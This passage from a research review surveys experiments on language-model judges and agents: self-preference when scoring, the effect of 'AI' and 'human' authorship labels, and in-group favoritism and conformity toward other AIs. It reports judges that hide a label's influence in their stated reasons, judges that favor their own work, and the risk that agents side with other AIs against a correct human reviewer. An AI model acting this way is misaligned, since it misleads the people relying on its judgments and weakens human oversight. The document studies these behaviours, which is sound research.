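Chae and colleagues avoided these problems by having models judge something that no model had written. Ten models each picked, from a pool of 200 sentences describing an event, style, character or setting, the 20 they considered most useful for a single story, which nobody then wrote. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. Since every sentence came from the same pool, the wording couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choice of sentences for 50.7% of the selections, compared with about 10% by chance.

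The same ten models then scored all 300 selections blind, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers fitted this equation:

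score = overall average + own-selection effect + judge's leniency + selector's quality + quality of this selection + error

The own-selection effect applies only when a judge scores its own selection. It was +0.181 with all ten judges, but fell to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their scores for every quality on two adjacent values.

A judge that barely distinguishes between selections can look biased without favoring its own. Suppose a judge gives every selection a 6, while scores across all judges average 4.5 and the other judges give this judge's selections a 3. The equation treats the judge as 1.5 points more lenient than average and its selections as 1.5 points worse than average, so it predicts that the judge will give its own selections a 4.5. The judge's usual 6 is 1.5 points higher than that, and the difference looks like self-preference.

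Chae and colleagues dropped two judges after seeing their scores, which could have biased the result. They also analyzed all ten judges, allowing the effect to differ between them, and again found no significant self-preference on average. The 95% interval was wide, from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect varied a lot between judges. The experiment therefore shows no general tendency toward self-preference once wording is controlled for, but individual models may still have one.

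The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally in the blind test, with one of its own and one by another model in each pair. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with "another language model". These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
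|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the score by more than 0.4 points, while changing the true source moved it by at most 0.02. The second figure is small partly because the researchers had picked pairs that the judge already rated equally. The evidence that the true source doesn't matter comes from the blind test.

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under "own".

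The effect also appeared with full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 evened out their style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

As in the labeling experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, the labels identified which work was the judge's own, so the results don't show that the judge would recognize its work without labels.

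This experiment compares a judge's own work with another model's, not AI work with human work, and both labels name a machine. The scores in the table could come from a judge that favors all machines over people or from one that marks down all AI work except its own. Adding a third label that attributes the selection to a person would distinguish these two cases.

### "AI" labels against "human" labels

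Haverals and Martin tested how AI and human labels affect readers' choices, using their pairs of passages, each with one from the published translation of Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one from GPT-4. A third of the 556 human readers saw no labels, a third saw correct labels and a third saw reversed labels. The 13 models did the task under the same three conditions. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

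| Labels | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Correct | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Reversed | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Shift from correct to reversed | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The models had no preference between the passages until they saw labels, and then strongly favored whichever one was labeled human. All 13 shifted in this direction, each by more than people did on average. Models may have shifted more because human readers can ignore a label, whereas a model has it in the prompt alongside the text.

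The original labels weren't evenly matched, because one credited Queneau, a famous author, and the other credited GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with models, first using the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", then "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shift was about the same size both times, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. However, each labeled pair had one AI label and one human label, so the test can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans.

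A label could even outweigh a rule that is easy to check. One of the styles is the lipogram, in this case a text without the letter "e". The published translation never uses the letter, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human. Some wrote that it had avoided the letter. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 when it was correctly labeled. These samples are small, but a difference in taste doesn't easily explain the models' mistake.

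In a larger experiment, 14 models each wrote versions of all 30 passages, and the same models judged them against Queneau's. They chose the AI version 54.5% of the time with no labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. In a third of cases, the same judge chose a different passage when the labels were swapped.

The judges' stated reasons also changed with the label. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction passage when the label was correct, and called them excessive when the passage was labeled as AI-written. When a judge's argument switched from supporting one passage to the other, it moved toward the passage labeled as human at least 85% of the time.

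Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this from people. Text about AI writing is often critical, and developers train models to treat human judgments as the standard. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments test neither.

These tests keep the text the same and change the label. But all the human-written texts have human wording and all the model-written texts have machine wording, so the tests don't separate the effect of wording from that of the true author.

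The penalty for a language-model label also appears when people wrote all the texts, so it doesn't depend on machine-sounding prose. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) put labels on 100 pairs of short stories and 100 pairs of answers to questions, all written by people. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled human and the other was labeled as a language model's, but 62% when the labels were swapped. This shift was 16 points for stories and 4 points for answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 22 points for stories and 6 for answers.

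Both judges also slightly preferred text labeled as a language model's to text labeled as coming from "an unknown source". The difference was only about four or five pairs in each set of 100, so it could easily be noise.

No judge mentioned a label when explaining its choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found the same order of preference, and the judges mentioned the source in at most 2% of their explanations. Asking a judge for its reasons is therefore a poor way to check whether a label influenced it.

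### Labels in a filename

The effects were much smaller when the label was only part of a filename. Popov used four documents that he had written and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an exam answer on an economic model and part of an unfinished book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality from 0 to 10. Each judge scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, for a total of 10,944 scores. One filename was "Document", and the others added "from" and a name: Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

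Popov's main comparison sets the three AI names against the average of the plain filename and "Sergey". The AI names lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Argon's by 0.20, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12. It looks as if Sonnet prefers AI authors. However, this comparison mixes a human name with no name at all. Popov's other comparisons contain enough information to separate the two, and give these differences from the plain filename:

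| Judge | AI names (average) | "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 |

Sonnet raised its scores about as much for an AI name as for "Sergey". It seems to have rewarded documents for having a named source, whether human or machine. The other two judges scored AI names below "Sergey". So on average, none of the three scored AI names above this human one, though they differed in how they scored AI names relative to no name.

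The averages don't show how much the results varied between documents. Compared with rival AI names, the name "Claude" raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer by 0.75 points but lowered it for the book extract by 0.56. Scores also depended on how the model received the document. When the filename was part of the prompt, Sonnet gave the exam answer 3.56 under the plain name and 4.25 under "Claude". When Popov had Claude open the document as an uploaded file, the scores were 4.77 under the plain name and 4.49 under "Claude". Repeating each request 152 times gives precise results for these four documents, but four are too few to show how the judges treat documents in general.

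Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 machine-written texts. Language models from the same three families each wrote texts for 30 assignments, such as an essay on Brexit or a report on sleep deprivation. The three judges scored every text under eight filenames, 12 times each. The table shows the main results in points out of 10.

| Judge | Own family's text, plain filename | Own-family name versus rival AI names, on own family's text | AI names versus human names, on all texts |
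|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

The first column adjusts for each judge's leniency and for the general quality of each family's writing. When texts had no author's name, Sol and Argon overrated their own family's texts and Sonnet underrated its own. A correct family name added a little for Argon and almost nothing for the other two. All three judges scored texts lower under AI names than under human names, and Sol and Argon did so on all 30 assignments.

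Sonnet's response to labels remained the least predictable. Popov estimates that about 63% of the variation caused by labels was consistent across texts for Sol and Argon, but only 18% for Sonnet. A general correction for label bias would therefore do little to fix Sonnet's scores on individual texts.

### Which AI, and how much it did

An AI label can also carry a particular model's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write and judge short blog posts on ten topics. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% of the time with correct ones. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without labels and 60% with correct ones, but only 18%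 when they were labeled as Gemini's. When labels name models, an apparent bias for or against a model's own work may simply be a shared preference for Claude. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming any model.

Not every task shows a large penalty. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much models agreed with short written statements. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than 1% in three models and raised it slightly in OpenAI's o3-mini. The same three models also agreed a little less when the statement was attributed to "a person", so part of this small effect comes from naming any source.

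The penalty seems to grow with how much the AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the section on how the authors used AI. Five language models and one model that returns only probabilities reviewed the versions. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating compared with stating that the authors had used no AI.

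A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, lowered some ratings. When the models gave only a rating, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its score by 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19. In a simulated conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers, the statement led both models to reject more of the papers they had accepted than a repeat review would have. The difference was 18 percentage points for Sonnet and 16 for Argon.

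Every reviewer rated a paper lower, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when it included a statement that AI had done everything. The largest reduction came from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating, and fell to 0.51 points when the model wrote a review first.

Leysen and colleagues call this a bias because the paper's content was the same and the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. I think they are only partly right. A paper doesn't show everything that happened in the research, so learning that an AI ran the experiments could justify trusting the results less. Of the statements that disclosed AI use, the "AI author" one was also the only one that lacked an assurance that the human authors took responsibility. This defense of the lower ratings doesn't work for Queneau's passages, because everything the judge needs is on the page.

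### How a taste for machine prose and an AI penalty can coexist

A judge can favor machine wording and still penalize the "AI" label, because the two can affect its score separately. Suppose a judge gives an unlabeled human text 50 points, machine wording adds 8 and an "AI" label subtracts 12. An unlabeled machine text then scores 58. Labeled "AI", it scores 46, less than the unlabeled human text, even though its wording still adds 8 points. A human text falsely labeled "AI" would score 38.

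Both effects appear in Popov's second study. Sol and Argon overrated their own family's prose when the filename named no author, and all their scores were lower under AI names than under human names. The larger experiment by Haverals and Martin shows something similar for machine text in general, though the models preferred it only slightly when authorship was hidden. It is therefore consistent for a shopping assistant to pick machine-written advertisements and for a literary judge to mark down a passage labeled "AI", since the advertisements had no authorship labels to trigger a penalty.

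Recent models can reliably identify unlabeled machine text, so it is less clear why judges don't seem to penalize it too. They may not work out who wrote a text unless asked. Or they may recognize machine text and penalize it, but like its wording enough to choose it anyway. In that case, blind tests understate how much they like the wording.

To test this, researchers could ask a judge whether a human or a machine wrote each unlabeled text before the judge scores it. If machine texts then lost some of their advantage, the penalty would depend on what the judge concludes about the author and not just on the word "AI" in the prompt. The question might make the judge stricter, so a control group of judges should answer an unrelated question first.

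The penalty is also evidence against one version of the group explanation, in which models favor text because a label places it on the side of AI. If that were true, the "AI" label should raise scores, but in most of these experiments it lowers them. Only the label "your own" reliably raises them. A label on a partner in a game may work differently, because it identifies who will gain from a choice rather than who did the work.

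## Treating AI counterparts as an in-group

An agent that learns it is dealing with another AI might see that AI as part of its own group and treat it better than it would treat a person. This could happen even if the agent would rate a text lower when told that an AI wrote it.

The in-group claim is that an agent gives more points, trust or cooperation to a counterpart described as AI than to one described as human, with nothing else changed, because it counts itself as an AI too. An agent that favored AI counterparts only because it expected them to be more accurate would show the same preference, but not for the reason claimed.

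It would count against the first part if agents treated human and AI counterparts equally. The second part would fail if agents still favored AIs after a prompt told the agents that they were human. It would also count against the second part if agents treated AIs from a rival group worse than people, because then "AI" would not be the group that mattered to them.

### Dividing points between groups

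Wang and colleagues modeled their points experiment on work with people that the psychologist Henri Tajfel published in 1970. In the first version, the researchers split the 64 agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. Agents could see only each recipient's group, and recipients could not see who had given them points.

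Sometimes both recipients came from the same group, so the agent had no group-based reason to favor either one. These choices served as a baseline for the mixed pairs, where one recipient came from each group.

The three tables differed in how much favoritism helped the agent's own side and hurt the other. In one, moving from the middle column to the first gave the agent's own side 12 more points and the other side 21 fewer. In another, the gain and the loss were both 6. In the third, the agent's own side gained 21 and the other side lost 12.

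When everyone was an agent, the agents favored their own group in all three tables, even the one where favoritism lost more points than it gained. One agent chose the middle column both for two members of its own group and for two outsiders, citing fairness each time. For a mixed pair in the same table, it chose the first column, which gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the outsider. It wrote that it wanted to support its own group member. The agents' choices flipped when the researchers swapped the rows of one table, so a habit of picking low-numbered columns can't explain the bias.

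When the other group was human, the choices for mixed pairs moved to the middle columns in all three tables and no longer differed significantly from the baseline. So the agents favored their own group over other agents but not over people, which is close to the opposite of what the in-group claim predicts.

The experiment is a weak test of the claim because the agents had little reason to think of themselves as AI. The researchers gave each one the profile of a middle-school student, with a name, an age and interests, and none of the prompts printed in the paper describes a member of the agent's own group as an AI. An agent playing a student in Group A has a reason to side with Group A, but not with machines. The first version shows favoritism in a minimal group, and the second shows that labeling the other group "human" can remove it.

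### Why the "human" label removed the bias

Wang and colleagues think that models absorb group favoritism from human writing about "us" and "them", and separately learn a norm of consideration for people. In their view, this norm suppresses the favoritism, without removing it, when an agent recognizes that it is dealing with a human. The restraint therefore depends on what the agent believes about its counterpart, and they report that the bias can return when an agent doubts that the counterpart is human.

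The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. One is that the agents became cautious about discrimination in general. In one condition of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused to do a minimal-group task 23.8% of the time when it had no persona, but only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time with either of two personas. Playing a character seems to make this model much more willing to treat groups differently. The agents in the points experiment were playing students, who would also be human, so being told that the other group was "human" may have made them drop that role and go back to answering as careful assistants.

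Another possibility is that any informative description of the other group would have weakened the bias. The experiment had no control in which the other group consisted entirely of, say, teachers or robots. The second version also dropped random assignment to groups, so the "human" label wasn't the only change.

If agents had given more weight to a human's points, the extra weight should have offset their favoritism to different degrees in the three tables, because the number of points given up through favoritism differed between them. Instead, their choices shifted to near the middle in every table, which looks more like a rule of splitting evenly.

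A better test would have an agent divide points between two outsiders, one human and one AI. An agent that follows a norm of consideration for people should give the human more, or at least protect the human from losses, while an agent that is generally cautious about discrimination should split the points evenly.

### Whose wrong answers models follow

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) put labels on both sides in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They tested 12 chat models with downloadable weights from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation, this time showing the answers of seven other participants, who were all scripted to give the same wrong answer without explanation. Conformity is the share of these trials in which the model switched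 to the majority's wrong answer.

The questions came from nine tasks, including science exams, logic puzzles and a text version of a line-length comparison. When the participants had no stated identity, conformity was 13.3%. In the AI-and-human version, the researchers told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" while others were human. Conformity rose significantly to 17.4% when all seven participants were AI. When all seven were human, it was 11.8%, not significantly different from 13.3%.

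The researchers also ran the test with two other divisions, one between arbitrary groups called Blue and Green and one between the model's own family and GPT models.

| Groups | Conformity to own group (%) | Conformity to other group (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 |

The gap between the two groups was smallest for AI and human, at less than half the gap between Blue and Green. Models seem to have given more weight to a meaningless color than to the difference between a machine and a person. Soffer and colleagues emphasize that the boundary between AI and humans produced the strongest in-group favoritism, which is true of the first column, but only by one point.

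The result for model families fits the in-group claim less well. All the participants in that test were AIs, yet a GPT majority swayed the models less than a human majority did in the AI and human test. The prompts differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, models seem to treat another AI as part of their group only when the prompt defines the group as AIs, which the words "like you" helped to do. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also attributes a group effect on cooperation to the prompt, specifically to the model-family labels that agents see. Part of its evidence comes from giving some agents false labels.

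In another version, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. A single ally like this usually makes it much easier for people to resist a wrong majority. For the models, the effect depended on the ally's group. When the ally was an outsider, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of trials on average across the three divisions, compared with 16.7% without an ally. The increase was smallest for the AI and human division, but Soffer and colleagues still see a risk that if several AI reviewers approve a change and one human reviewer rightly objects, the objection could make an AI agent more likely to side with the other AIs.

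Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. When models explained their reasoning before answering, conformity with no stated identities fell to 6.7%. Averaged over the three divisions, conformity to the model's own group was 8.1% and conformity to the other group was 5.6%, neither significantly different from 6.7%. Only the color groups still had a small effect in both directions. With reasoning, a correct ally from the model's own group also helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders. Many current agents reason before they act, so the figures without reasoning probably overstate how much identity matters to them.

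### Whether models just expect AIs to be right

Following a participant's answer doesn't benefit that participant, and a model might follow AI participants only because it expects AIs to be good at science questions. In that case, the first part of the claim would hold for this task, but the second would not.

The color groups are the best evidence against this reading. "Blue" implies nothing about accuracy, yet a Blue majority raised conformity almost as much as an AI majority did. A group label can therefore produce nearly all of the effect without any belief about who is more accurate. If models had combined group loyalty with a belief that AIs are more accurate, the gap between AI and human should have been wider than the gap between Blue and Green.

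That argument is incomplete, because deference to humans may also have narrowed the gap. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to human input, which could keep them from discounting human opinions as they do those of other outsiders. The same deference could hide a tendency to treat AIs as more accurate.

Models also respond to claims about reliability. When the researchers described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned", without saying whether the model itself was, conformity rose to 19.6%. When they described the majority as lacking that credential, it fell to 6.2%. A model may take safety as a general sign of trustworthiness, even though being safe isn't the same as being good at science questions, and it may treat "AI assistant" the same way. The 3-point rise for Blue and the 4-point rise for AI could therefore have different causes.

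The experiment can't settle this, because Soffer and colleagues always told models their true identity in the AI and human test, to avoid role-playing. If models were instead told that they were human participants, a model that favors its own group should follow the human majority more, while a model that favors the more accurate source should keep following the AIs. The line-comparison task could also help, because its prompt presents it as a study of visual perception, where people ought to have the advantage. A model that goes by accuracy should therefore follow humans at least as readily as AIs there.

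### What a bare label does over time

Arbitrary groups are a useful comparison because they show how much favoritism a meaningless label can cause. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran 500-turn simulations with 20 agents in two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as giving a compliment, staying neutral, gossiping or criticizing. The simulation scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1. The scores started at 0.5, rose after friendly actions and fell after hostile ones.

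Lee tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When agents couldn't see their partners' groups, none showed a bias. When they could, all six models directed more friendly actions at their own group, and by the end the agents' trust scores were 0.014 to 0.100 higher for their own group. In one simulation, a Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group trusted two partners equally, with a score of 0.50 for each. It gave the partner from the Tilon group a neutral greeting, and on the next turn it complimented the partner from its own group.

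The trust scores partly reflect the rules of the simulation. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other, and the scores go back into the prompt, so small differences build up. Lee estimates that complimenting one's own group one percentage point more often widens the trust gap by about 0.012 over 500 turns. The agents' choices measure the models' behavior better. Qwen3 agents complimented members of their own group 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders, while the least biased model, OLMo, cooperated with its own group only 6.3 points more often.

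Lee also expected competition to increase the bias, or at least not reduce it. In a third condition, agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. The bias didn't increase significantly in any model. In Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062, and in OLMo it disappeared.

### When giving costs something

Lee's second 2026 study, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, had agents divide points once instead of running a long simulation. Chen (2026) reports in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that the agents again favored the arbitrary group they belonged to. Chen points out that this study shares a weakness with the one by Wang and colleagues, because in both the agents gave away points they could not have kept.

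To find out whether this matters, Chen ran a similar task in two versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the free version, an agent splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the costly version, it can also keep points for itself. Favoritism is the difference between what the two recipients get:

favoritism = points to own group − points to other group

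An agent that splits the points 8 to 2 has a favoritism of 6. The label effect is how much favoritism rises when the agent can see the group labels, before it has any history with the others.

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect when the agent could not keep any points. Chen reports a median effect of about 6 points for these models, which fell to about 2 when the agent could keep points. The wording of the version where the agent kept nothing also seems to have encouraged favoritism. In a smaller test, more than half of the splits were all-or-nothing. Deleting the reminder that the agent would "receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25%. Chen concludes that having nothing at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership.

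However, some of the fall from 6 to 2 occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps seven of its ten points has only three left to give, so its favoritism can't exceed 3. In the smaller test, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. If an agent that used to split ten points 8 to 2 divided the remaining six in the same proportions, its favoritism would be 3.6. Being able to keep points therefore did make agents more even-handed, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

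Chen's larger finding is that agents copy what they have seen. In the main experiment, eight agents played ten rounds of dividing points before the test. For most models, this history affected costly choices more than the label did. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label had an effect of 1.84 points, and history added another 3.77. The effect of history also extended to strangers who carried a group label but had never played.

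Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other group. The table shows the results for seven models. The first two columns give the label effect, and the last three give favoritism in the costly version after each script.

| Model | Label, free | Label, costly | Groups favored themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
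|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 5.73 | 0.93 | −5.61 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

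After watching their own group favor the other one, every model ended up giving more to the other group. If the agents had a fixed loyalty to their own group, their favoritism should have weakened rather than reversed. Some of this may be repayment, because a groupmate who favors the other side has also given the agent less. In another script, the groups favored themselves, but one groupmate had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models then gave more to the outsider. But repayment can't explain how agents treated labeled strangers, who had given them nothing.

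GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points almost evenly after live play, and Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. Chen's explanation is that Astra's agents began with even splits and so had only even splits to copy. When Chen showed Astra a history of groups favoring themselves, it favored its own group too. Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward the other group but hardly any favoritism toward its own. No group in the study was human, so a norm of consideration for people can't be the reason. A general reluctance to favor one's own side would fit better, and something similar could have produced the even splits with humans that Wang and colleagues found.

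The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini. The nine stronger OpenAI models showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

In the first version of the points experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their default model, and agents lost nothing by giving. In Chen's tests, the same model showed only a modest label effect even when giving involved no loss, and a smaller one when it did. The bias between groups of agents may therefore be weaker wherever an agent has something to lose, so a norm of consideration would have less bias to restrain.

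### Warmth toward AI or coldness toward people

An agent that gives more points to an AI than to a human could be favoring the AI or penalizing the human. To distinguish the two, a test needs a third counterpart whose identity isn't stated. Suppose the agent gives the AI 6 points and the human 4. If it gives the third counterpart 4 points, it is treating the AI unusually well. If it gives 6, it is treating the human unusually badly.

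With arbitrary groups, labels seem mainly to disadvantage outsiders. In the color test by Soffer and colleagues, a majority from the model's own group raised conformity by 3 points, while a majority from the other group lowered it by 9. Lee found a similar pattern in the Falcon model, where average trust was 0.671 when labels were hidden. When labels were visible, trust in the agent's own group stayed at 0.670, but trust in the other group was 0.624. The agents were cold toward outsiders but not hostile. Trust in outsiders still rose from its starting point of 0.5, and none of Lee's six models criticized or gossiped more when labels were visible, though they gave outsiders fewer compliments.

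Models don't quite treat groups the way they write about them. Hu and colleagues found that chat models expressed significantly less hostility toward out-groups than models without chat training, but no less warmth toward in-groups. Soffer and colleagues suggest that chat training may soften how models talk about outsiders without changing how they treat them.

People seem to be an exception to this coldness. The agents in the points experiment split evenly with humans, and the models in the conformity experiment followed human majorities about as often as unlabeled ones. Neither experiment found that agents treated people worse when they believed them to be human. The experiments used different models and tasks, so their agreement is some evidence that the result isn't specific to one setup.

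The evidence for warmth toward AI is limited. It consists mainly of the rise in conformity from 13.3% to 17.4%, in models from 2025 or earlier that answered without reasoning. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that models may assume the unlabeled study participants in the baseline are human. If so, the baseline is a second human condition, and the result shows only that models conformed more to AI answers than to human ones. They may still have done so because they expected AI answers to be more accurate, and no AI benefited from their conformity.

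Chen's costly task would be a good way to test the claim, with one recipient described as AI, one as human and one left undescribed. If agents mostly copy what they see, recent models should split evenly between humans and AIs at first, and favor AIs only after watching other AIs do so.

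## Human fluency and minimal-group effects as analogies

Psychologists found similar patterns in people long before language models. People tend to like and believe what they can process easily, much as a language-model judge might favor text with low perplexity. They also give more to members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, much as Wang and colleagues' agents did when dealing with other agents. If models favor machines for the same reasons, decades of research on people could help predict when this will happen. But similar behavior can have different causes, so each step of each analogy needs to be tested.

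### Ease and belief in people

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a piece of information. Clear print, readable handwriting and a familiar accent all increase it, according to a review by Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), *Metacognitive experiences as information*. People like things more when they feel easy to perceive, and are more likely to believe statements that feel easy to process (Wänke and Hansen, 2015, *Relative Processing Fluency*). The usual explanation is that people notice the ease but not its source, and take it as a sign of something good about the content.

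Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read against the white. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Color has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so ease of reading is the likely cause.

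The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to like something more if they have encountered it before (the mere exposure effect) and to believe a statement more if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies of the illusory truth effect, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They did so partly because they were concerned that journals favor positive results, which would make the average effect look too large.

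Ease of processing doesn't always make a statement more believable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, by Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, reports that repetition doesn't make statements more believable when people focus on accuracy. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) taught people to treat ease as a sign that a statement was false, although this was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color. People therefore seem to learn how to interpret ease, and they can learn to interpret it differently.

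The closest human counterpart to low perplexity is familiar wording. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) studied phrases that pair a limit with a number. Large numbers more often follow a lower limit, as in "more than 900", and small numbers more often follow an upper limit, as in "less than 5". People processed the common pairings faster and more accurately, and were more likely to believe claims that contained them. However, "more than 900" and "more than 5" also differ in meaning, so this experiment separates wording from content less cleanly than the one with colors.

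### The fluency analogy, step by step

Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

1. Machine-written text is easier for a model to process than human-written text.
2. The model has an internal signal of this ease while it judges.
3. The model treats the signal as evidence of merit.

The perplexity measurements support the first premise only if low perplexity counts as ease. People read easy text faster and with fewer errors, but a standard language model does about the same amount of computation whether the next token is likely or unlikely. The analogy therefore assumes that high perplexity affects a model the way difficulty affects a person.

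Chat models showed lower uncertainty when reading their own answers, which is some evidence for the second premise, but that experiment did not test whether lower uncertainty affects a verdict.

The evidence for the third premise comes almost entirely from research on people. Search systems offer a partial parallel, because retrievers learned their preference from examples, much as participants in Silva and colleagues' experiments learned what ease meant. But perplexity predicted that preference poorly, so the retrievers hadn't simply learned that ease is good.

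Repetition would allow a better test, because it makes a text more predictable without changing a word. Suppose a shopping assistant has to count the words in one of two advertisements before choosing between them. When that advertisement appears again, the model can predict nearly every word from the earlier copy, so the advertisement's perplexity falls sharply. If the third premise is true, the assistant should choose that advertisement more often. If its choices don't change, low perplexity alone doesn't make a model favor a text. The assistant might take the counting task as a hint that the product matters, so in a control condition it should count the words in a list of the product's features instead.

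Researchers could also vary the contrast between texts. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that ease of reading affects truth judgments most when it is unexpected, so that a clear statement seems truer after several that were hard to read. If models work the same way, a model judge should score a machine-written text higher after several surprising human texts than after several other machine texts.

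### Tajfel's experiments

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) began the experiments on groups with *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*. They asked 14- and 15-year-olds to estimate the number of dots on a screen or to choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. They then assigned the participants to groups at random, but privately told each one that the assignment was based on those answers. Each participant divided money between pairs of other participants, never themselves, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

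In one of the two tables that *Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) reprints, the two payments always add up to 23. Participants slightly favored their own group, and their average choice fell between a 14–9 split and a 13–10 split.

Another table makes participants choose between getting more money for their own group and getting more than the other group. Here are five of its thirteen columns, as a member of the Kandinsky group would see them.

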